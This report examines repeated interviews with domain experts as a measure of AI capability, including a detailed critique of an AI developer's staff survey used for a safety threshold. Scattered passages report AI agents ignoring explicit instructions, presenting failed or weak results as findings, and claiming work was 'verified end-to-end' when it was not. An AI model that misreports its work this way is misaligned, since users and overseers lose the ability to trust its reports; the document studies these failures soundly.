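# Repeated interviews with domain experts as a measure of AI capability

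## What the method is and what it assumes

Repeated expert interviewing is a way of tracking what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Researchers recruit people who practise a skilled occupation, such as mathematicians, engineers, biologists or artists, and interview them at intervals about the AI in their work, asking largely the same questions each time. They take changes in the answers as a sign that the AI has changed. Social scientists have used the same design for decades to track health, income and voting. Researchers have only recently applied it to AI, and most of the evidence on how well it works there comes from related methods, namely single rounds of interviews, repeated questionnaires and panels of forecasters.

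AI is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model and compare the scores. But Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks itself, concedes in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that a test that has to run automatically, quickly and often can only include "clean", close-ended tasks. Much professional work is different. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes jobs in which one task depends on another, the goal changes while people are working towards it, and colleagues disagree afterwards about whether the result was any good. Even a demanding test can leave out most of an occupation. *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research-level mathematics questions, covers finding and proving answers, the most measurable stage of mathematical research,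 but not choosing questions or building theories. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says this has happened to a well-known test that rates models by the length of the software tasks they can finish.

Developers already rely on practitioners' judgement where tests are inadequate. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the survey was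 weak support for it.

The Epoch AI essay on jobs offers a more deliberate version of the idea. Its writer gave AI systems three tasks from his work and judged each result by whether he would use it. He proposed that people in many fields do the same regularly. Interviewing a group of experts every few months is a way to collect such judgements without asking each expert to run an experiment.

### What counts as capability

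Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone competent uses it, whether or not anyone yet uses it that way. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao frames claims about future capability as hypotheses with several blanks: the task, the field, the tools, the cost, the human supervision and the criterion of success. Until someone fills in these blanks, "AI can prove lemmas" is hardly a claim. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) holds that most of the public debate about AI in mathematics concerns which of the filled-in versions are true.

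In conversation, people easily mistake four other quantities for capability: uplift (how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it), amount of use, satisfaction, and forecasts.

- In skilled hands, the best available AI system could write a suite that meets her standard for eight of the ten. This is its capability.
- A suite takes her eight hours by hand and six with AI, checking included. Her uplift is 8/6, or about 1.33.
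- Her employer allows AI on three modules a month, so her use is three.
- She finds it dull to check machine-written code and gives the tool two points out of five for satisfaction.
- She forecasts that within a year it will manage all ten.

If the employer lifts the restriction next month, her use may rise from three to ten while the capability stays at eight. Someone who had asked her only how much she uses AI would mistake this for a large improvement in the technology.

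These quantities also differ in real data. Workers whom Epoch AI surveyed in the United States reported saving time on only 37% of the tasks in which AI assisted with part of the work, so use does not guarantee uplift. Uplift can even be negative. In an early 2025 trial, which METR (2026) summarises in an update on its experiments, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without. Uplift also depends on whether one counts speed or value. The 349 technical workers in a survey by METR (2026) put their gain in speed at a median of 3x, but the gain in the value of their work at 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned software engineers twice, six months apart, and found consistently positive views of productivity alongside a worsening experience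 of the work, so satisfaction need not follow perceived productivity. Other studies collect forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make monthly predictions about AI, and the 25 AI researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* spoke mostly about the future. Such answers are informative about what experts expect but are a poor guide to what an AI system did last month.

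### Interviews, panels and waves

A structured interview has the same questions in the same order for everyone, while a semi-structured one also lets the interviewer add follow-up questions. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of AI in workplaces, started with standard questions for every participant ("What AI products or services do you use?") and then asked open ones, such as whether there was anything the person would never use AI for. Fixed questions make answers comparable between people and between years, and follow-ups let the interviewer find out what someone meant by a vague answer such as "it worked". A questionnaire also has fixed questions, but no interviewer to ask for clarification.

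A panel is a fixed group of people whom researchers question repeatedly, and a wave is one round of questioning. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, interviewed a panel of Chinese digital painters in five yearly waves, using the same interview guide each time. Researchers can instead draw new people for each wave, as Anthropic (2026) does in a monthly survey in which an AI interviewer questions a fresh random selection of Claude users. Fresh samples reach more people and avoid tiring anyone with repeated questions, but they cannot show how any one person's view changes. Vella and Blincoe point out this limit in the yearly developer survey of the programming site Stack Overflow.

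This report illustrates the difference with an imaginary panel of 40 experts, which it also uses for all later calculations. Two interviewers question 20 experts each, in several waves, and every interview includes the question "Which tasks did AI complete to your standard last month?" Each expert accounts for 2.5 percentage points of any percentage calculated for the whole panel.

Say that 16 of the 40 name a certain task in the first wave and 22 name it in the second, a rise from 40% to 55%. If the second 40 were new people, the standard error of that rise (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be

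√(0.40 × 0.60/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points, against a rise of 15. Chance could easily produce it. If they are the same people, and eight began to name the task while two stopped, the standard error is

√(8 + 2 − (8 − 2)²/40) / 40 ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points, and the rise is about twice that, roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously. The gain comes from the stability of individuals. It disappears if an expert's answer in one wave tells nothing about her answer in the next.

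Bringing in new experts can also reverse the measured trend. For the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, computer scientists judged whether AI could solve the questions in a numeracy test for adults. AI's rated performance fell by 14 percentage points in five years according to the majority opinion of the full groups, but rose according to the majority opinion of the six experts who took part both times.

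In the recurring question, "complete" excludes partial help, and "last month" limits answers to recent events the expert can remember, rather than predictions. "To your standard" lets the expert decide what counts as success. The expert is best placed to apply that standard, but may also change it without saying so. The question leaves the tools, cost and supervision in Tao's blanks unspecified, so the interviewer has to ask about them. A true report that AI completed a task proves that it can, but the absence of a report may only mean that the expert never tried.

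### Studies that come close

Few studies use the full method. Some repeat their interviews, but not with experts. *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025), for example, interviewed 14 students four times each over a semester. Other studies ask experts about capability, but only once, as when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew on expert interviews to identify eight limitations of current AI systems. The table compares the main examples on the method's five features. A dash means the study had a single round.

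| Study | Same people | Repeated | Interviews | Experts | About capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Yes | 5 yearly waves | Yes | 11 professionals, 6 hobbyists | Partly; mainly agency and attitudes |
| *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* | Yes | 4 times, about monthly | Yes | No, students | No, perceptions |
| OECD | 6 of 11 | 2016 and 2021 | No, ratings and workshops | Yes | Yes |
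| Murphy and colleagues | Yes | Monthly | No, questionnaire | Yes | Forecasts |
| Vella and Blincoe | 95 in both rounds | Twice | No, questionnaire | Yes | No, productivity and experience |
| Anthropic, monthly survey | No | Monthly | Yes, by an AI | Not chosen for expertise | Partly; mainly changes at work |
| AISI | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Field and colleagues | – | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly forecasts and risks |
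| Anthropic staff survey, reviewed by METR | – | No | No, questionnaire with some follow-up | Yes | Yes |
| METR, survey of 349 workers | – | No | No, questionnaire | Yes | No, uplift |

The painters' study is closest to this method in design, and the OECD's is closest in subject. But even the OECD's experts rated AI on test questions rather than on tasks from their own month of work.

### The six premises

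To read a trend in capability from interviews, one has to assume several things about the people and about the handling of their answers. A little notation shows which errors matter. Let R₁ and R₂ be the shares of the panel that name a task in the first and second wave. Let C₁ and C₂ be the shares of the original 40 for whom the AI could in fact have completed it, in competent hands, to the standard they held at the start. The error in each wave is E = R − C, and so

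R₂ − R₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (E₂ − E₁).

If experts overstate AI capability by ten points in every wave of interviews, the measured level is wrong but the trend is correct, because a constant error cancels when waves are compared. Errors that grow or shrink between waves distort the trend, and the method relies on six assumptions that rule them out.

1. Experts meet the capability in their work. If six members of the panel get access to an AI system between two waves, the count can rise from 16 to 22 without any change in the system. The opposite failure is a capability that exists out of the panel's sight. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Skill matters as well: the Epoch AI writer who tested his own job reckons that he uses AI more than 99% of people do, and still suspects that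 others get more out of it.

2. They report it faithfully when asked. People forget, and some have reasons to impress the interviewer or to protect their trade. In METR's early-2025 study, participants overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. A finished task is probably easier to report than an hour saved, since the expert does not have to imagine a month without AI, but that is a reason for hope and no proof.

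3. Coding preserves what they said. To code a transcript is to sort its passages into categories according to written rules, the codebook. An engineer says that the AI "mostly got it" and that she fixed two lines. A coder who files this under "assisted" in one wave and under "completed" in the next has manufactured progress. Meng and colleagues added new codes at every wave, which suits a study of how painters' ideas evolve and would be risky in a count of completed tasks.

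4. Their standard stays the same. One of the OECD's returning experts rated AI at 70% on the numeracy test in 2016 and at 2% in 2021. He explained that he had assumed a more general system the second time. Researchers call such a change in the respondent's own yardstick a response shift, and it can hide progress as well as invent it.

5. Those who stay represent those who began. Of the 158 engineers who answered Vella and Blincoe's first questionnaire, 95 also answered the second. At that rate the panel of 40 would be down to 24 after one interval. If the people who leave are mainly those who have given up on AI, the remaining answers improve by themselves.

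6. Reports move with the AI and not with publicity. One of the painters, curious about image generators in 2021, told Meng and colleagues a year later: "I tried again this year, and honestly, it became worse." The generators had in fact improved a great deal. She went on to complain that people were posting AI art everywhere and that it all looked the same to her. Perhaps the flood of images had soured her on the tools, or perhaps it had taught her to see faults that she had missed before, in which case her standard had moved too. The transcript fits both readings.

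## What practitioners can see that benchmarks miss

The first premise is that experts encounter AI's capabilities in their own work. If they do, they should notice things that a benchmark score leaves out, and two physics benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 suggest how much that can be. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and a place to run code, on 50 unpublished problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 without hints. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, each running from the literature review to the finished manuscript. None of the 26 AI model configurations tested passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%).

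Working physicists supplied the material for both tests, but *FrontierPhysics* covers far more of their work. The paper reviews the attempts and attributes the failures mainly to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and less to gaps in knowledge or errors of execution.

Chandra and colleagues noticed something similar while recording a near-perfect score. A good physicist who finds a problem too hard looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, and the researchers found current agents bad at this. When asked for new problems, the agents also dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The researchers based these remarks on their own experience and on conversations, and admitted that they could not quantify them. An interviewer could collect such remarks from 40 people and interview them again six months later.

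### What shows up in daily work

Most of the interview evidence comes from single rounds. In the largest set of interviews with scientists, Anthropic (2025), an AI interviewer questioned 125 of them for 10 to 15 minutes each. One microbiologist described a bacterial strain whose cells had to reach particular colours before each step could begin. People have to see these differences to understand them, and seldom write them down. Such tacit knowledge rarely gets into a benchmark because question writers need something written to start from. The anecdote is weaker as evidence about AI, since the microbiologist did not describe showing a model the cells and watching it fail.

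A mechanical engineer in the same interviews said that AI was good at designing experiments, but that budgets, time and the supply of specimens often ruled out the "ideal" design. A grader who saw only the design might well give it full marks.

Then there is the cost of checking. A mathematician told Anthropic that with verification included, the work took about as long as before. Some arithmetic shows why two experts can use equally accurate AI and disagree about its value. Say a task takes *h* hours by hand. The AI needs *a* hours for a draft, the expert needs *c* hours to check it, and with probability *q* she has to throw the draft away and do the task herself. Her expected time is

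a + c + qh.

Let *h* = 8, *a* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.25. If checking takes one hour, the total is 3.5 hours, less than half of *h*. If checking takes five and a half hours, the total is eight hours and she saves no time. The expert knows the checking time, *c*, which a benchmark score doesn't measure because it is at best an estimate of *q*.

Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the scientists' interviews (about 99 of 125), while technical limitations came up in 27% (about 34). A scientist who cannot rely on an answer without redoing the work may still have a correct answer, in which case her complaint concerns uplift rather than capability. The 79% should therefore not be read as reports that AI failed. To measure capability, an interviewer has to ask whether the output turned out to be wrong or the scientist could not tell. The data are also limited because Anthropic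 recruited the scientists through crowdwork platforms and the interviews are a year old, which is a long time for this subject.

Experts also judge which results matter. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said AI can produce ideas in bulk, and the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few.

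These were mostly opinions about the future, but a later experiment supports them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed lines of research close to the ones the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of two and one out of six.

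The same experiment shows why it helps to watch an AI system for longer than an afternoon. Someone who watched only the start would have seen sensible plans and working code. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

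*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, with seven theoretical physicists who all described AI as beginning to transform their field. Juan Maldacena uses it to search the literature and do some calculations, and says more and more physicists find it helpful with calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". Andreas Karch, of the University of Texas at Austin, now runs one of his old papers a day through GPT-6 Astra to look for missed errors, and says it returns comments on nearly every one. No benchmark designer had asked whether AI could audit a physicist's life's work, and Karch found out by trying it on his own papers. These are a journalist's interviews, though, and OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.

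Who sits on the panel affects what it can observe. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and academics, who more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, since people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Either way, a panel of academics and a panel of company staff could assess the same technology in the same month and give different answers.

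### Eight AI researchers in 2024

The forecasts in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) are old enough to check against what has happened since. In the interviews, Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers about their daily work and how far AI would automate it over the next five years. Two were extremely optimistic and expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Two were pessimistic, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected useful assistance but little full automation.

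A little over two years later, the optimists look closest to right on engineering. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did roughly what the optimists had described, although on only two projects. One optimist had thought that a model might manage its successor's training. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with part of the training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document published with the model does not mention this. Six of the eight had doubted that AI would soon manage sample tasks such as fitting a new attention mechanism into an existing model and testing it, and that doubt now looks mistaken. The pessimist's upper bound is harder to judge, because the later figures, such as the gains of 1.4x to 2x in value that METR collected, are other people's estimates of their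 own work.

The eight did better at predicting which work would be automated first. In the full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), all of them expected automation to concentrate on implementation and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results, and so far it has. They also identified the obstacles well. One asked how a researcher should tell, when an agent reports that a new design does not work, whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. This problem arose in an October 2026 Epoch AI test described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models.

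The eight people interviewed were better at describing what was difficult than at predicting how long it would stay so. Eight is too few to support a general rule, but this is a reason to ask a panel about last month rather than the next five years.

### Reports of success and reports of failure

An expert's report that a model did a task is stronger evidence than a report that it cannot. One documented success is enough to show that the capability exists, but experts who say a model cannot do something may have used an old model, written a poor prompt, lacked access or never tried.

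One problem in *TheoPhysEval* asks for the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in a particular four-dimensional setting. Solving it requires finding an earlier paper on a similar five-dimensional case, adapting the equations, and writing a numerical routine that handles their awkward end points. The answer is a number that nobody could guess. Suvrat Raju, a co-author of the earlier paper, needed about a day. He and his colleagues estimate that before modern agents, the few other people able to solve it would have needed several days. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer from a single prompt, while two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

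This report fills in all of Tao's blanks. It states the task and field, the tools were web search and a computer, nobody supervised the work, the average cost was under three dollars a problem, and success meant matching a number. The report shows that AI can do this calculation, but it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed, because the researchers ran the full set only once under each condition.

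A success reported in less detail supports a narrower claim. Kagan-Kans mentions a Turkish physicist who wrote in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to recreate the core of his PhD thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. If the thesis or papers based on it were online, the model may have learned some of the results in training. Chandra and colleagues found that agents scored nearly as well without web access as with it, and concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the literature. The physicist's report shows that the model can reproduce such work, but not that it could have done the work first.

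Kagan-Kans also reports that in about May 2026, Raju gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published, and it got the answer wrong. If interviewed that week, he could truthfully have said that it couldn't solve his problem. By September, leading models were solving about 60% of the problems he had collected from colleagues. Then GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90%. Raju's team showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Its answer was that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and agreed, which raised the score to 49 out of 50. Karch had written one of the faulty solutions. An answer that an expert marks wrong against a known solution may therefore turn out to be correct.

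Other denials are too general to check. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity at an event covered by Physics World, said that the best physicists give the answer that departs from the consensus, "which is what AI is incapable of doing". He may be right, but as reported he named no model, task or attempt, so his remark is an opinion and can't be used as a measurement.

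An interviewer who hears "it can't" should therefore first ask whether the expert has tried. Some of the scientists Anthropic interviewed worked in classified settings where security rules made it hard to use language models at all, so their "it can't" could mean that they weren't allowed to use one. If the expert did try, four more questions help.

- Which model was it, and with what tools? On the 50 physics problems with web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 solved 21. A physicist who used only GLM could truthfully deny more than half of what AI could do that month.
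- When was it? One of Owen's interviewees complained in 2024 that the reasoning of GPT-4 was "a little bit too shallow" for designing low-level code. Because he named the model, nobody has to mistake this for a statement about AI in 2026.
- How many times did you try, and what did you give it? If an AI system succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, an expert who tries three times has a chance of 0.7³, or 34%, of seeing only failures. It takes nine failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Nine attempts with the same bad prompt are hardly independent, so the interviewer needs to know what changed between them.
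- May we see the output? Another expert can then judge whether it really failed. This question would have exposed the mistakes in the physicists' own solutions.

Kirgis and colleagues give an example of a well-documented denial, stating which model failed, when, with what budget and by whose standard. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. They released much of the material so that others can dispute their conclusions. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, and they should, because stronger ones have come out since August.

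The imaginary panel of 40 shows how much these questions matter to a trend. In the first wave, 16 experts name a certain task as one that AI completed and 24 do not. Suppose only six of the 24 made repeated, competent attempts with a current model and can show the failed output. The other 18 never tried, had no access or used an old model. Assume the reported successes and documented failures are genuine. Then C₁, the share of experts for whom AI could have done the task, is at least 16/40, or 40%, and at most 34/40, or 85%. In the second wave, 22 experts name the task, so C₂ is at least 55%. This increase in reports doesn't establish progress, because C₁ may already have been higher than 55%.

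If 20 of the 24 can document their failures, C₁ is at most 20/40, or 50%, and the capability must have risen by at least five points. The raw counts, 16 and then 22, are the same in both cases.

### Grading the work instead

When the interviewer asks to see the output, the interview starts to resemble a rival method, in which experts set tasks for the AI and grade the results. Epoch AI regularly runs a test of this kind based on its own work, following the essay in which one of its researchers tried to automate his job. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). According to Hong and colleagues, graders use the criteria that a human employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The best two models averaged 65%, but the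 graders would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the models' 65% may have come from the easier criteria.

The next round came on November 17, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Experts who read the work gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 a score 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The physicists and AI researchers had described similar problems in conversation. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch could not have relied on them for the grading.

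Grading solves much of the problem with denials. The grader knows which model ran and when, can see the output, and can include tasks that practitioners have never thought of giving to an AI. She is also more likely to catch false successes. Epoch's graders noticed the 22% of runs with no answer, whereas a busy researcher who received GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment might have glanced at the write-up and told an interviewer the next month that AI had completed it to her standard.

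Expert review also has weaknesses. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Each review took an expert days, which is why the study covers only two papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described. It cites earlier work that found invented or invalid results in about 80% of coding-agent tasks. Someone who has worked with the agent for a month and tried to build on its results is more likely to notice such problems than someone who reads the paper once.

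When tasks have a clear end product, repeated grading tracks progress in a way that interviews can hardly match. In the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. But the index doesn't test whether an AI can decide what to ask for, because the client has already decided that. Making such decisions is a large part of what scientists and senior engineers do.

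Interviews can also record tasks that AI has mastered after a benchmark drops them. Epoch removed a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult but holds down the average score, so progress looks slower than it is. If someone asked Epoch's staff every few months what AI had completed to their standard, they could still name the chart.

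## How questions and interviewers shape the answers

The second premise, that experts faithfully report what they have seen, can fail even when the experts are honest. An expert's answer depends on how she understands the question, and she may describe the same month of work differently to a colleague, an employer and a chatbot. The best-documented example is the staff survey that Anthropic used in early 2026 to judge how much Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

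### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

Anthropic's safety policy at the time had a threshold that a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company used to show that models were below the threshold with tests, because a model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Because the tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 based the decision mainly on the survey.

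The main question was whether three months of better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act) could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. Anthropic said that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The card gives the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

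Anthropic had reasons for these choices. Several of the five had contradicted themselves, such as by calling the model a possible replacement while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. It admitted that people who use a model less are less able to judge it. It also thought that asking staff about their real work might be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It still treated the answer as uncertain, describing the case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and writing the kind of sabotage risk report that a model above the threshold would have required.

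Outsiders were less comfortable with the use of an employee survey. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to it with "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6*, though he agreed with the decision to release the model.

Anthropic did not publish the survey questions, but METR had seen them. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey"; ASL-4 was the stricter safety level at stake. Staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The table with the crucial question had a heading about the capabilities a replacement would have "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read it knew what the company expected before they answered. METR thought the title and heading could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it rated the problem as minor.

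METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 2% had to choose the same option as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, which few people would call very low, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write down any percentage.

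The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, finding none who believed that the model qualified would be compatible with about 17% of the staff believing it did, because 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. METR suggested surveying more people next time and describing how much access each person had to the model and for how long. It also doubted that people can judge how much a model they have barely used would improve with better tools.

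Anthropic also followed up with only the five. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Following up with only one side also distorts the count even when the conversations are neutral. Suppose four of 16 people believe that a model qualifies, and a quarter of each camp misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of the four believers and three of the 12 others. Following up with those six corrects three mistakes and leaves three yes answers, but nobody contacts the believer who said no by mistake. The new count of three is closer to the truth than six, but this procedure can only undercount, whereas contacting all 16 would have given the correct count of four.

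The count of zero was not quite right either. One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, and Anthropic counted this person as a no because the first answer "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

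METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of the model and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Another weakness of the survey as a measure of capability is that its main question asked for a forecast. The staff's comments about their own work are more useful because they report what the model had done. Some said that it had finished week-long tasks in less than a day with some hand-holding, but that it missed simple solutions and lost track of things in large codebases.

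### The next survey and the end of surveys

In April 2026 Anthropic asked 18 people similar questions about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. The company suspected that a clarifying conversation would again lower these numbers, but did not hold one this time.

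The published results rose from 0 of 16 (0%) in February to 5 of 18 (28%) in April, but the first answers barely changed, from 5 of 16 (31%) to 5 of 18 (28%). Nearly all of the apparent rise comes from the follow-up, which Anthropic carried out in February but not in April. Comparing first answers isn't a good measure of progress either, because the answer options may have differed slightly and, with samples this small, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points.

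Anthropic concluded that the April answers were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement. Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the answers were inconsistent with it being one. Whether they were depends on how staff would answer if the model did qualify. In February, the company had expected such a model to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the organisation. If each of the 18 people had a 60% chance of saying yes, the chance of five or fewer doing so would be below 1%. But staff may be slow to notice that a model qualifies, or may apply a higher standard than the policy does. If each had only a 30% chance of saying yes, the chance of five or fewer would be 53%, and the survey would do little to rule out that the model is a replacement. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

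Later system cards rely less on counting opinions. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, Anthropic's main argument was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic supported this with failures from a sample of 886 day-to-day uses. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it described a rebuilt revenue report as "verified end-to-end", but the report gave an error as soon as the user ran it.

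The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 again starts from daily use, and adds a test in which models look for the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers had already solved. Anthropic thinks a true replacement would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. METR's assessment of the model used benchmark scores, a few tests, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic employee. These assessments still use expert testimony, but alongside other evidence.

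In one way, the change has made the judgement harder to check. For Mythos Preview, a single official concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers after talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this conclusion was hard to make "legible". METR could criticise the February survey in detail because it had a title, a list of options and a count, whereas a reviewer has much less to examine in an official's general impression.

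### A share of votes is not a probability

Careful wording is wasted if someone later reports the answers as answers to a different question. This happened with the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members forecast AI progress. The survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, then announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

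The survey had not asked for chances. It had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, as the best match, when 2030 is over. That is a forecast of a vote. An expert's best guess of the vote share is

expected share = Σ P(outcome) × (share of the panel that would choose "rapid" after that outcome).

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" equals the probability that most of the panel will choose it only if the panel would be unanimous whatever happens. An expert who is sure that progress will be mixed and that a fifth of the panel will call it rapid would answer 20%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will. Another expert would also answer 20% if he expected a 20% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid" and an 80% chance that nobody will.

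The institute asked indirectly because no referee can announce in 2030 which scenario came true. It can, however, poll the panel again and reward those who predicted the vote. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute reworded its report and public announcement within weeks. It now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

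Critics also disliked the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can produce a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a record label's. They thought this was too much progress to call slow, and that the survey offered no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". He added that some people believed the slow scenario had already arrived. If experts who read the same description disagree about whether it fits the present, an interviewer can't assume that "AI can do freelance software jobs" means the same thing to everyone on a panel.

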